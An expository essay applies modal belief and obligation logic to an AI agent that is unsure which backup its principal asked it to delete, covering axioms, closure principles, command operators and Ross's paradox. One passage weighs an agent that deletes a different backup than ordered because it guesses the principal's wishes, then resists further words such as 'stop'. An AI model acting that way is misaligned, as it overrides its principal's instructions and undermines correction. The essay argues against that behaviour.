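# Representing an AI agent's uncertainty about its principal's instructions in formal logic

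## The problem and the modal logic it uses

Modal logic is the study of operators such as "it is necessary that", "the agent believes that" and "it ought to be that", which turn one statement into another. Two of its branches are doxastic logic, which deals with belief, and deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. Philosophers developed both in the middle of the twentieth century, and computer scientists later used them to specify how programs should reason and behave. Describing an AI agent that works for someone requires both. The agent's obligations come from its principal, the person or body whose instructions it should follow, and the agent can be wrong or unsure about what those obligations are.

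Suppose a principal writes "Delete the old backup" to an agent. There are two backups, A and B, and the agent does not know which one the principal means. Let *a* stand for "the agent deletes A now" and *b* for "the agent deletes B now". If the principal means A, the agent ought to delete A, and if the principal means B, it ought to delete B. Deleting the wrong backup could permanently destroy data.

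The agent has no grounds for believing that it ought to delete A, or for believing that it ought to delete B, but it can safely believe that one of these two obligations holds. The standard logic also implies that the agent believes it ought to delete A or B, an obligation it could apparently satisfy by deleting the wrong one. Whether the logic makes the agent believe too much depends on a few rules, all of which come from one simple idea about possible worlds.

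### Worlds, belief and obligation

A possible world is a complete way things could be. For the backup example it settles, among other things, which backup the principal means and what the agent does. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, define a Kripke model, the standard structure for modal logic, as a non-empty set of worlds, an accessibility relation for each operator, and a valuation that fixes which basic statements are true at which world. An accessibility relation is just a set of arrows from worlds to worlds. Belief and obligation need one each:

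- *w* R_B *v* means that *v* is compatible with everything the agent believes at *w*.
- *w* R_O *v* means that *v* is ideal by the standards in force at *w*, so that whatever ought to be the case at *w* is the case at *v*.

The belief operator B and the obligation operator O then have truth clauses of the same shape:

- Bφ is true at *w* if and only if φ is true at every world *v* such that *w* R_B *v*.
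- Oφ is true at *w* if and only if φ is true at every world *v* such that *w* R_O *v*.

"Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. Each modal operator has a weaker counterpart. ¬B¬φ means that the agent considers φ possible, and ¬O¬φ means that φ is permissible.

Four worlds are enough for the example. At *w*₁ the principal means A, at *w*₂ the principal means B, and at neither has the agent deleted anything. The agent's beliefs leave exactly these two open. The only world ideal relative to *w*₁ is *v*₁, where the agent deletes A and keeps B. The only world ideal relative to *w*₂ is *v*₂, where it deletes B and keeps A. (Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ each be ideal relative to themselves.)

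Under these clauses, O*a* is true at *w*₁, because *a* is true at *v*₁, and false at *w*₂, because *a* is false at *v*₂. The agent's beliefs leave *w*₂ open, so BO*a* is false. By the same reasoning, BO*b* is false. But O*a* or O*b* is true at each of the two open worlds, so B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) is true. The agent believes that it has one of the two obligations, but it does not believe that it has either one in particular.

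This works only because the ideal worlds differ between *w*₁ and *w*₂. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* distinguishes an absolutist conception, on which the same norms apply at every world, from a relativist conception, on which the norms vary from world to world. On the absolutist conception, the same worlds are ideal everywhere, so O*a* is true at every world or at none, and the agent cannot be unsure whether it is true. The model has to let the norms vary because an agent that is unsure about an instruction is unsure which norms are in force.

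### The usual axioms

The truth clauses alone yield a weak logic called K. Adding conditions on the arrows yields stronger logics, and Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, matches each condition with the axiom it supports. The usual choice for belief is KD45, whose name combines the labels of its axioms.

| Label | Axiom | In words | Condition on R_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes a conditional and its "if" part believes its "then" part | None |
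| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent's beliefs are consistent | Serial: every world has an arrow to some world |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If the agent believes something, it believes that it does | Transitive: if *w* sees *u* and *u* sees *v*, then *w* sees *v* |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: if *w* sees *u* and *v*, then *u* sees *v* |

KD45 leaves out axiom T, Bφ → φ, which would make every belief true, so an agent can be convinced that its principal means A and be mistaken. *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) describes the usual practice of using KD45 for belief and S5, which includes T, for knowledge. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* presents KD45 more simply, replacing the arrows with a single set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The set must contain at least one world but need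 not contain the actual one. In the backup example the set is {*w*₁, *w*₂}.

The agent does not believe O*a*, so by axiom 5 it believes that it does not believe O*a*, and likewise for O*b*. It therefore has beliefs about its own ignorance, which is useful for a rule such as "ask the principal when unsure".

These idealisations include logical omniscience, the assumption that the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The introspection axioms also carry a risk. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the same belief axioms and proves that a logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann "crashes" when it has to cover reflective sentences, roughly sentences about the agent's own belief in those very sentences. The simple language of B and O cannot form such sentences, so the problem does not affect the backup example, but it might well affect a system with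 a richer language.

For obligation the usual choice is KD, which logicians call standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary propositional logic plus two axioms and a rule:

- Axiom K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If a conditional ought to hold, and its "if" part ought to hold, then its "then" part ought to hold.
- Axiom D: Oφ → ¬O¬φ. Nothing is such that both it and its negation ought to be the case.
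- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is Oφ.

Axiom T fails for O more obviously than for B, because people and programs often violate their obligations. In the model above, O*a* is true at *w*₁ but *a* is false there.

Axiom D corresponds to the condition that every world has at least one ideal world. *Deontic Logic*, the textbook chapter, explains that if no world is ideal relative to *w*, then "φ holds at every ideal world" is true for any φ, so everything is obligatory at *w* and nothing is permissible. The chapter also cautions about what O means. Someone who has promised to cook dinner and whose child then needs a doctor has two conflicting duties, but all things considered ought to fulfill only one of them. Axiom D is plausible for O in this all-things-considered sense. It would poorly describe the raw orders a busy principal sends out in a week, since those may conflict.

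Obligation uses KD rather than KD45 because axioms 4 and 5 would add claims about obligations concerning obligations, such as Oφ → OOφ, which are doubtful when standards vary between worlds. The choice makes little difference here because, according to the same chapter, KD and KD45 agree on every formula in which no deontic operator stands inside another, and BO*a* and its relatives are all of that kind.

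### The closure principles

Under a closure principle, an operator that applies to some statements also applies to others that follow from them. Most problems in deontic logic, and most of the proposed repairs, concern inheritance, aggregation, necessitation and the replacement of equivalents. Axiom D is a consistency condition and not strictly a closure principle, but it is listed with them because it determines whether obligations can conflict. In the table, *r* stands for "the agent reports what it has deleted".

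| Principle | Statement | A harmless instance |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | If φ logically implies ψ, then Oφ implies Oψ | If the agent ought to delete A and report it, it ought to delete A: O(*a* ∧ *r*) → O*a* |
| Aggregation | Oφ and Oψ together imply O(φ ∧ ψ) | If the agent ought to delete A and ought to report it, it ought to do both: (O*a* ∧ O*r*) → O(*a* ∧ *r*) |
| Necessitation | If φ is a logical truth, then Oφ | It ought to be that the agent deletes A or does not: O(*a* ∨ ¬*a*) |
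| Axiom D | Oφ implies ¬O¬φ | If the agent ought to delete A, it is not the case that it ought to leave A alone: O*a* → ¬O¬*a* |
| Replacement of equivalents | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then so are Oφ and Oψ | An obligation to delete A and report it is an obligation to report it and delete A: O(*a* ∧ *r*) ↔ O(*r* ∧ *a*) |

Each row also holds for B, with "believes that" in place of "ought". The rows are easy to check against the truth clause. For example, inheritance holds because if φ is true at every ideal world, and φ cannot be true without ψ, then ψ is true at every ideal world.

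Inheritance does not appear among the axioms of standard deontic logic because it follows from them in three lines. The sign ⊢ marks a theorem:

1. ⊢ φ → ψ (the assumption that φ logically implies ψ)
2. ⊢ O(φ → ψ) (from line 1, by necessitation)
3. ⊢ Oφ → Oψ (from line 2, by axiom K)

Replacement of equivalents then follows by applying inheritance in both directions. To derive aggregation, note that φ logically implies ψ → (φ ∧ ψ), so inheritance gives Oφ → O(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)), and axiom K turns this into Oφ → (Oψ → O(φ ∧ ψ)). Conversely, from Oφ and O(φ → ψ), aggregation gives O(φ ∧ (φ → ψ)), and inheritance then gives Oψ, which establishes axiom K. So an operator is normal, meaning that it obeys K and necessitation, exactly when it obeys inheritance and aggregation and applies to every logical truth. Anyone who rejects a result of inheritance therefore has to give up K or necessitation too.

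Necessitation looks like the easiest rule to give up. It makes something obligatory at every world, even one with no agents and no norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the rule mostly as a convenience that keeps O within a well-studied family of logics. A set of lecture notes, also called *Deontic Logic*, makes the rule less troubling by reading Oφ as "φ follows from what the norms require". Logical truths are then obligatory because everything entails them, and nobody has to do anything to fulfill them. That reading is defensible, but it changes what O means and makes inheritance true almost by definition.

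### From von Wright to Hintikka

Modern deontic logic began with a paper that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The paper, reprinted as *Deontic Logic* (von Wright 1956), applies his operators to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and not to statements. He took permission as basic and called an act obligatory when its negation is not permissible. His Principle of Permission, which holds that either an act or its negation is permissible, is the ancestor of axiom D. He rejected necessitation because he saw no logical argument that would settle whether a tautologous act is obligatory. Rejecting necessitation alone does not remove inheritance, however, because he kept the law that O(A ∧ B) is equivalent to OA ∧ OB. If doing A entails doing B, then "A" and "A and B" are the same act, so OA gives O(A ∧ B), which gives OB. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's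 *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* notes another limit of the system. Since A names an act and OA is a sentence, the two cannot be combined in one formula, so the system cannot express "the agent ought to do this and does not". Prior, Anderson, Kanger and Hintikka soon applied the operators to statements, as is now usual, and von Wright followed them in the 1960s. Hilpinen and McNamara's *Deontic Logic* dates the "standard" systems and their formal semantics to the same decade.

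Logicians had axioms for belief before they had a good account of what the axioms meant. Carnap, Prior, von Wright and others saw that talk of knowledge and belief follows regular patterns, but, as *Wheres the bridge Epistemology and Epistemic logic* (2012) recounts, philosophers could make only limited use of this without a suitable semantics. Jaakko Hintikka supplied one in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) summarizes his idea as a partition principle, on which any attitude towards a statement divides the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. Obligation can be treated the same way, since the standards in force divide the worlds into the ideal ones and the rest, so one model can hold both B and O. Hintikka did not permanently settle which axioms to use. His own logic of knowledge, according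 to *Epistemic logic* (2009), was a version of S4, which lacks axiom 5.

### Commanding an obligation and describing one

B and O attach to statements, and "Delete the old backup" is not a statement. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised the resulting difficulty, known as Jørgensen's dilemma, in the late 1930s. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Commands are neither true nor false, so they seemingly cannot be premises or conclusions. Yet people reason with them constantly and apparently well. Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* gives an example based on a pattern that Henri Poincaré described in 1913: open the door; nobody can open the door without first unlocking it; therefore, unlock the door. An agent told to delete the old backup reasons in much the same way when it learns that A is the old backup and concludes "delete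 A".

Hansen argues that commands are neither true nor false, because a mismatch with the world makes a description false but does not do the same to a command. If the world does not match a command, the fault lies with whoever failed to carry it out, and the command is still a command.

Jørgensen favoured a method from Walter Dubislav, which pairs each command with the description that is true when someone obeys it, reasons from description to description, and turns the result back into a command. Hansen objects that the same method fails for other expressions, such as doubts. If a man is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco, then he is staying in San Francisco, but one can doubt the first without doubting the second. So the method needs a further argument to show that it works for commands when it fails for doubts. That argument cannot be that one command brings others into existence.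 Hansen quotes the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik's example that Jesus said "love your neighbour" but never said "love Mr. X", and no rule of logic can make it a fact that he did.

The more common response, on which deontic logic mostly relies, is to distinguish a norm from a normative proposition, which is a statement that a norm is in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example "You may park here for one hour". An authorized official can grant permission by saying this. A passer-by can use the same words to report an existing town rule, and only this report is plainly true or false. Some philosophers dispute that the two uses exclude each other, since the official's words may also make themselves true. The distinction also leaves open the harder question of whether a body of norms that requires φ and requires ψ also requires both together, and what about the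 norms would make it so. In standard deontic logic, the joint requirement follows by aggregation, regardless of what the norms are.

An account of the agent's beliefs has to distinguish creating an obligation from describing one, because to believe something is to take it to be true. The principal creates an obligation by writing "Delete the old backup", and the agent can obey or disobey that message but cannot believe it. "The agent ought to delete A" describes an obligation, so the agent can believe it, and it is false if the principal meant B. The "ought" in BO*a* always describes an obligation, as it would if a passer-by said it.

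## Writing an instruction and the doubt about it as formulas

The operator O expresses what ought to happen but not why. An agent may fail to believe O*a* because it takes the message for a joke, because it cannot tell which backup the principal means, or because it suspects that the principal has no authority over backups. With only B and O, we would write all three cases as ¬BO*a*. To distinguish them, we need an operator for the instruction itself. Let C*a* mean "the principal has commanded that the agent delete A".

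C*a* reports the content of what the principal said, so it can be false. Where the words are ambiguous, as in "the old backup", what the principal meant determines the content. The agent can see the text of the message but not whether it amounts to C*a* or C*b*. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, give an agent separate belief operators for observation, communication and rules of thumb, which they call defaults. They assume that observational beliefs are true, while the other two kinds can be false. In their scheme, the agent observes that the text arrived. A guess that "old" means the backup with the earlier date would be a default belief, which a reply from the principal could overturn.

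### Four doubts about one message

Let *t* stand for "the principal has authority over the backups", and let [*m*]φ mean that φ is true in every possible result of doing *m*. The second notation comes from dynamic logic, the modal logic of actions.

| Doubt | In the backup example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Did the principal command anything? | The message may be a draft, or a line quoted from an old email | ¬B(C*a* ∨ C*b*) ∧ ¬B¬(C*a* ∨ C*b*) |
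| What did the words mean? | The principal gave an order, but "the old backup" fits both A and B | B(C*a* ∨ C*b*) ∧ ¬BC*a* ∧ ¬BC*b* |
| Did the principal have authority? | The order clearly concerns A, but another department may own A | BC*a* ∧ ¬B*t* ∧ ¬B¬*t* |
| Which act would fulfill the command? | The agent ought to delete A, but A is on one of two unlabelled disks | BO*a* ∧ ¬B[*wipe 1*]*a* ∧ ¬B[*wipe 2*]*a* |

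An agent that is unsure whether it received a command considers a world possible in which neither C*a* nor C*b* holds, while an agent that is unsure only about the command's meaning has ruled that world out. An agent with both doubts considers three kinds of world possible: those in which the principal ordered the deletion of backup A, the deletion of backup B, or nothing.

It is easy to put a forged message in the wrong row. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues separate two basic questions of computer security: "who is speaking?" and "who is trusted?". If an intruder may have written the message, the agent does not know who is speaking, and the doubt is about C because the principal may have commanded nothing. If the principal certainly wrote it but may have no right to decide about A, the doubt is about *t*. Checking a signature helps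 detect a forgery but does not establish whether the principal has the right to decide about A.

In the case of the disks, the agent believes O*a* but knows of no act that would carry it out. It may believe [*wipe 1*]*a* ∨ [*wipe 2*]*a*, that one of the two acts would delete A, without believing either part. Van der Hoek and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of "can", under which an agent can bring about φ by doing *m* only if it knows that it has the ability and the opportunity to do *m* and that φ would result. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), which presents one of a family of logics about what agents "see to", starts from the view that not knowing how to fulfill an obligation is, in principle, an excuse for not fulfilling it. The excuse does not cancel the obligation, so O*a* remains true. Asking the principal may not help, because the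 principal may know no more about the disks than the agent does.

*AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning* (Farjami, 2024) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which concerns facts, from normative uncertainty, which concerns the principles one should follow. The doubts described so far are empirical. The agent with the two backups may be clear about its principles, but it lacks a fact on which its obligation depends.

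### From a command to an obligation

C*a* and O*a* are different claims, and neither implies the other in logic alone. A bridge principle connects them:

(*t* ∧ Cφ) → Oφ: if a principal with authority has commanded φ, then φ ought to be the case.

Abadi and colleagues write "A says *s*" for a statement or request by A, and define their bridge, "A controls *s*", as "if A says *s*, then *s*". A server that accepts "A controls *s*" for a file deletion will delete the file when A asks. Their formalism has no explicit operator for commands or obligations, and a server that executes whatever it concludes does not need one. For an agent that can fail or disobey, the rule C*a* → *a* would be wrong because it would imply that every command is carried out, so the bridge has to end in O*a* instead.

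Their definition also shows why *t* should be a separate statement. "If A says *s*, then *s*" is an ordinary conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, so someone who has never mentioned the backups would "control" their deletion. This does little harm in access control, where administrators list the trusted parties explicitly and nobody infers trust from silence. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, point out the same defect in conditional obligations of the form ψ → Oφ, which hold automatically at every world where ψ is false. The bridge above is also an ordinary conditional, so it has to be assumed true at every world in the model, and nobody should draw conclusions from its truth at a single world.

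The agent must also believe the bridge. Suppose it believes *t*, C*a* ∨ C*b*, and the bridge for both *a* and *b*. Then at each world it considers possible, either C*a* holds, and so O*a*, or C*b* holds, and so O*b*. Hence B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) holds. If it didn't believe the bridge, it would know that it had received an order but draw no conclusion about what it ought to do.

The bridge principle does not hold in reverse. A retention policy might require the agent to delete A even if the principal never mentions it, so ¬C*a* does not imply ¬O*a*.

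It is less clear whether an unread command already creates an obligation. The bridge implies that it does, because C*a* is true once the principal has sent the message. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan start from the opposite intuition in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. In their example, a physician has no obligation to treat a sick neighbour while she doesn't know he is ill, but acquires one when his daughter tells her. An agent's designer can accept both verdicts by distinguishing the objective ought, which depends on what the principal actually commanded, from the subjective ought, which depends on what the agent knows or believes. O in the backup example is the objective ought.

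### The order of the operators

Four formulas with the same few symbols make four different claims:

- BO*a*: the agent believes that it ought to delete A.
- OB*a*: it ought to be that the agent believes it is deleting A.
- B(O*a* ∨ O*b*): the agent believes that it has one of two obligations, to delete A or to delete B.
- BO(*a* ∨ *b*): the agent believes that it has a single obligation, to delete A or B.

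BO*a* expresses a belief about a duty, while OB*a* expresses a duty to have a belief. Duties can also concern knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of a bank guard who ought to know that someone is robbing the bank, which puts O outside a knowledge operator. An instruction such as "be aware of what you delete" has the same form. Engesser and Ciabattoni's formalism allows beliefs about obligations but excludes obligations to have a belief.

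In B(O*a* ∨ O*b*), "or" is outside O and expresses the agent's ignorance of which duty it has. In BO(*a* ∨ *b*), "or" is part of the duty itself, as when a principal says "delete either one, I don't mind which". The second formula still follows from the first under the standard rules, by inheritance.

### The backup model, formula by formula

In the four-world model, the agent cannot tell *w*₁, where the principal means A, from *w*₂, where the principal means B. Their ideal worlds are *v*₁ and *v*₂, respectively. To evaluate OB*a*, the model also has to specify what the agent believes at the ideal worlds. Suppose the agent knows what it is doing there, so it considers only *v*₁ possible at *v*₁ and only *v*₂ possible at *v*₂. These belief arrows satisfy the KD45 conditions. Pφ ("φ is permissible") abbreviates ¬O¬φ.

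| Formula | At *w*₁ | At *w*₂ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*a* | true | false | *a* is true at *v*₁ and false at *v*₂ |
| BO*a* | false | false | O*a* fails at *w*₂, which the agent considers possible |
| OB*a* | true | false | The agent believes *a* at *v*₁ but not at *v*₂ |
| B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) | true | true | O*a* holds at *w*₁ and O*b* at *w*₂ |
| BO(*a* ∨ *b*) | true | true | *a* ∨ *b* holds at *v*₁ and at *v*₂ |
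| B¬O*a* | false | false | O*a* holds at *w*₁ |
| P*a* | true | false | *v*₁ is an ideal world where *a* holds; *w*₂ has none |
| BP*a* | false | false | P*a* fails at *w*₂ |

At *w*₁, OB*a* is true because the agent ought to delete A knowingly, but BO*a* is false because the agent does not believe that it ought to delete A. The truth value of OB*a* depends on the assumption about the ideal worlds. If the agent at *v*₁ deleted A while still unsure which backup it was deleting, OB*a* would be false at *w*₁, although O*a* would remain true.

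The table gives the designer's view of the agent. *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff on distributed artificial intelligence, describes two uses of such logics. An agent can reason with the formulas, or a designer can use them to specify and verify the agent from outside. The designer can stipulate that *w*₁ is the actual world and read off that O*a* is true. The agent has no access to that column and can use only what holds at both *w*₁ and *w*₂.

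It is common to give each operator its own accessibility relation. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) uses one relation for what each agent knows and another for each obligation that one agent owes to another, which would suit an agent with several principals. Engesser and Ciabattoni keep the accessibility relation for belief but drop the ideal worlds. They instead list which obligations hold at each world, treating O*a* as a basic fact like *a*. Much less then follows from O*a*. Ideal worlds explain why O*a* is true, but they also bring all the consequences of inheritance.

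### Lacking a belief and believing a negation

An agent that believes it has no obligation to delete A satisfies B¬O*a*, while an agent with no view on the matter satisfies ¬BO*a* ∧ ¬B¬O*a*. The sentence "the agent doesn't believe it has to delete A" can describe either agent, but the two differ in what they believe they may do.

The formula ¬O*a* is equivalent to P¬*a*, so an agent that believes ¬O*a* believes that it may keep A. It might also believe that it may delete A, or it might believe that deleting A is forbidden. An agent with no view on O*a* does not believe that it may keep A. The agent in the model has no view on O*a* and does not believe P*a*, so it believes neither that it may keep A nor that it may delete it.

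Software can mistakenly treat "I know of no prohibition" as "I may". The first is ¬BO¬*a*, which is true in the model, and the second is BP*a*, which is false. An agent that confused them would conclude that it may delete either backup. Sometimes a policy deliberately makes silence count as permission. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) describes a rule by which one party grants a user access to a resource unless a second party has said that the user may not have it. It also says that most logic-based access control follows the opposite principle, granting access only when the policy entails it. Either default can be sensible, but someone with authority has to choose it, since neither follows from the logic of belief.

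A rule can also refer to the doubt itself. In an example from Engesser and Ciabattoni, an autonomous car has the goal of moving right for an emergency vehicle but no belief about whether a cyclist is there. A rule that forbids moving right *if the car believes there is a cyclist* does not apply, but one that forbids it *if the car cannot rule out a cyclist* does. The matching rule for backups would be "do not delete a backup if the principal may have meant the other one", which forbids both deletions in the model.

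In standard deontic logic, this cautious rule cannot use the same operator as O*a*. At *w*₁ the rule yields O¬*a* and the bridge yields O*a*, and axiom D rules out having both. Engesser and Ciabattoni use a logic in which an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses two operators instead. With two operators, the agent objectively ought to delete A and subjectively ought not to, and the two formulas do not conflict.

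### Whether a command includes its consequences

B and O obey inheritance and aggregation. Should C obey them too? Abadi and colleagues make "says" a normal operator, so it obeys both. In their logic, a speaker also says every logical truth and everything that follows from what the speaker has said.

They have a practical reason, which a file-deletion example by Garg and Abadi illustrates. *Automating Access Control Logics in Simple Type Theory with LEO-II* (2009) reproduces it with three premises:

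1. If the administrator says that file 1 should go, it should go.
2. The administrator says: if Bob says that file 1 should go, it should go.
3. Bob says that file 1 should go.

The premises should imply that file 1 should go, and deriving this requires closure. The logic has an axiom *s* → (A says *s*), which turns premise 3 into "the administrator says that Bob says that file 1 should go". By closure, this and premise 2 give "the administrator says that file 1 should go", and premise 1 then gives the conclusion. The administrator never actually stated that file 1 should go, but a server that refused Bob's request would be misreading the policy.

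The axiom *s* → (A says *s*) does not work as a theory of reports, though. Applied to C, it becomes *b* → C*b*. If the agent deleted B by mistake, the axiom would imply that the principal had commanded the deletion, and with authority in place the bridge would make the mistake obligatory. An axiom that works for deciding whether to grant a request may be useless for recording who said what. *Variations in Access Control Logic* (Abadi, 2008) compares several candidate axioms for "says", some from modal logic and others from security ideas such as delegation.

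Plain closure, without that axiom, causes milder trouble. It implies that the principal commanded the agent to delete A or not delete A, and that a principal who ordered the deletion of A also ordered the deletion of A or B. If the principal wrote "delete A" on Monday and "keep A" on Tuesday, aggregation would give C(*a* ∧ ¬*a*), from which inheritance derives Cφ for every φ. Van der Hoek and colleagues argue that closure is an even worse idealisation for wishes and goals than for belief, because agents do not generally want all the consequences of what they want. Commands seem closer to wishes, since a person who gives an order has not issued a list of its consequences, whereas a database can reasonably be said to "contain" what follows from its entries.

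Farjami offers an intermediate option with an operator called Up. It collects whatever follows from each statement on its own but never combines two statements. It does not derive a contradiction from "delete A" and "keep A", so the two messages no longer generate every possible command. It would still derive "delete A or B" from "delete A".

For a record of instructions, it is better to give C almost no closure and draw inferences with O. If the principal commands *a* ∧ *r* (delete A and report it), the bridge gives O(*a* ∧ *r*), and inheritance for O then gives O*a*. The agent acts on this consequence, as a sensible hearer would, but the record does not attribute it to the principal. This requires neighbourhood semantics for C, which replaces the arrows with a list of commanded contents at each world. A content is the set of worlds at which a statement is true, and Cφ holds at *w* when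 the set of φ-worlds is on the list for *w*. Logically equivalent statements are true at the same worlds, so replacement of equivalents still holds, but the other closure rules fail.

In the backup model the list for *w*₁ contains just the set of worlds where the agent deletes A, and the list for *w*₂ just the set where it deletes B. So C*a* ∨ C*b* is true at both worlds and C(*a* ∨ *b*) at neither. (Four worlds are slightly too few for this purpose. The agent deletes A only at *v*₁, where it also keeps B, so "delete A" and "delete A and keep B" would count as the same command. Adding a world where the agent deletes both separates them.)

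This choice moves the unwanted conclusions without removing them, since O(*a* ∨ *b*) is still true at both worlds. It does let a designer search for obligations with no matching command and inspect each one. Some will be harmless, like the O*a* that came from C(*a* ∧ *r*). Conflicting orders also remain a problem. However few rules C obeys, two authorised commands, C*a* and C¬*a*, give O*a* and O¬*a* by the bridge, which violates axiom D.

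### Commands as evidence of what the principal wants

On a rival approach, a command does not create an obligation by itself. Farjami repeats three principles for aligning AI systems with people: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This approach treats the message "Delete the old backup" as behaviour that gives evidence of what the principal wants. Let Wφ mean "the principal wants φ". The bridge becomes Wφ → Oφ, and the message matters only because it makes W*a* or W*b* more likely.

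The approach is useful because people misspeak and leave most of what they care about unsaid. The principal never ordered the agent to keep the other backup but surely wants it kept, and W covers that without a separate rule.

The two bridges give different results when the words are clear but the agent thinks they are mistaken. Suppose the principal writes "Delete A", and the agent believes that the principal has mixed up the labels and wants B gone. The command bridge yields O*a* and the wants bridge yields O*b*. People who want an obedient agent object that deleting B replaces an instruction with the agent's own guess. If the guess is wrong, the principal loses a backup that no one told the agent to touch. The evidence for the guess may also be weak. Farjami cites a "no-free-lunch" result by Stuart Armstrong that many different utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) fit the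 same data about a person's behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot identify what the person wants. The objection holds even if the agent judges well, because once it is confident enough about W, further words, including "stop", can hardly change its mind. A principal can also want A gone without ordering its deletion, because they prefer to decide later.

Defenders of the rival approach can correctly reply that obedience needs guesses about wants too, since no agent can tell C*a* from C*b* in "Delete the old backup" without considering what the principal is likely to want. But this supports a smaller role for W. Evidence about wants can help the agent choose between readings that the words leave open, with probabilities over the readings if needed, while the obligation still comes from C. It should not supply a reading that the words exclude. The boundary is sometimes blurred, as with slips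 of the pen and sarcasm, where the words seem clear and the meaning is not. Having both operators helps in those cases. An agent that believes C*a* ∧ W*b* has recorded a mismatch between the order and the apparent wish, and can ask the principal about it before deleting anything.

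## When doubt between two instructions becomes an instruction to do either

An agent that cannot tell which backup the principal means believes O*a* ∨ O*b*. In standard deontic logic it then also believes O(*a* ∨ *b*), just as it would if the principal had left the choice to it. The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ *a* → (*a* ∨ *b*) (propositional logic)
2. ⊢ O*a* → O(*a* ∨ *b*) (line 1, inheritance for O)
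3. ⊢ *b* → (*a* ∨ *b*) (propositional logic)
4. ⊢ O*b* → O(*a* ∨ *b*) (line 3, inheritance for O)
5. ⊢ (O*a* ∨ O*b*) → O(*a* ∨ *b*) (lines 2 and 4, by cases)
6. ⊢ B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) → BO(*a* ∨ *b*) (line 5, inheritance for B)

The proof uses inheritance twice for O and once for B. It never uses aggregation or axiom D, so a logic that drops only those still proves the result. Making the agent a weaker reasoner would stop the proof at line 6, but line 5 would remain a theorem. O(*a* ∨ *b*) would still be true at both worlds the agent considers possible, even if the agent didn't infer it.

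### What the derived belief hides

We add a world *w*₃ to the model to compare the doubtful agent with one that really has a choice. At *w*₃ the principal has said that the agent may delete either backup, and the agent has not yet deleted anything. Both *v*₁ (delete A, keep B) and *v*₂ (delete B, keep A) are ideal relative to *w*₃. The agent with a choice considers only *w*₃ possible, while the doubtful agent considers *w*₁ and *w*₂ possible.

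| Formula | Agent in doubt | Agent with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| BO(*a* ∨ *b*) | true | true |
| BO¬(*a* ∧ *b*) | true | true |
| B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) | true | false |
| B(O¬*a* ∨ O¬*b*) | true | false |
| BP*a* ∧ BP*b* | false | true |
| B(P*a* ∨ P*b*) | true | true |

The top two rows agree, and so would any other row of the form BOφ. For both the doubtful agent and the agent with a choice, BOφ is true exactly when φ holds at *v*₁ and at *v*₂. A program that stores its obligations as a list of every φ for which BOφ is true therefore has the same list in both cases. Adding "but not both" to the instruction doesn't distinguish the cases, because both lists already include it.

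The difference survives in formulas that the list leaves out. The doubtful agent believes that it has one of two specific duties, and also that one of the two deletions is forbidden. The agent with a choice believes neither, and it believes that each deletion is permissible. (The last row is a trap of its own. "One of these is permissible" is true for both agents, and for the doubtful one it gives no permission to do anything in particular.)

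Checking permission works better. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the principal meant one particular backup or didn't mind which, so it considers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ all possible. B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) is now false, because neither duty holds at *w*₃. A program that inferred free choice from this would be wrong, since the principal may still have meant A. BP*a* and BP*b* are also false, so a program that checked them would correctly not infer free choice.

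### Ross's letter

The step in line 2 has troubled logicians since 1941, when the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published *Imperatives and Logic*. Ross criticized Dubislav's method of deriving one command from another through descriptions. The method turns the command "Post the letter!" into the description "you post the letter". That implies "you post the letter or burn it", which the method turns back into the command "Post the letter or burn it!" According to Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen* ("Alf Ross again"), Ross thought it obvious that the second command does not follow from the first.

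Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, suggests that the paradox is perhaps sharpest in this original form. Anyone who accepts the inference, as the philosopher R. M. Hare did, must accept that a person who burns the letter satisfies a command, though only the derived one. Because "or" can introduce any alternative, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived commands, and such commands seem unable to guide anyone.

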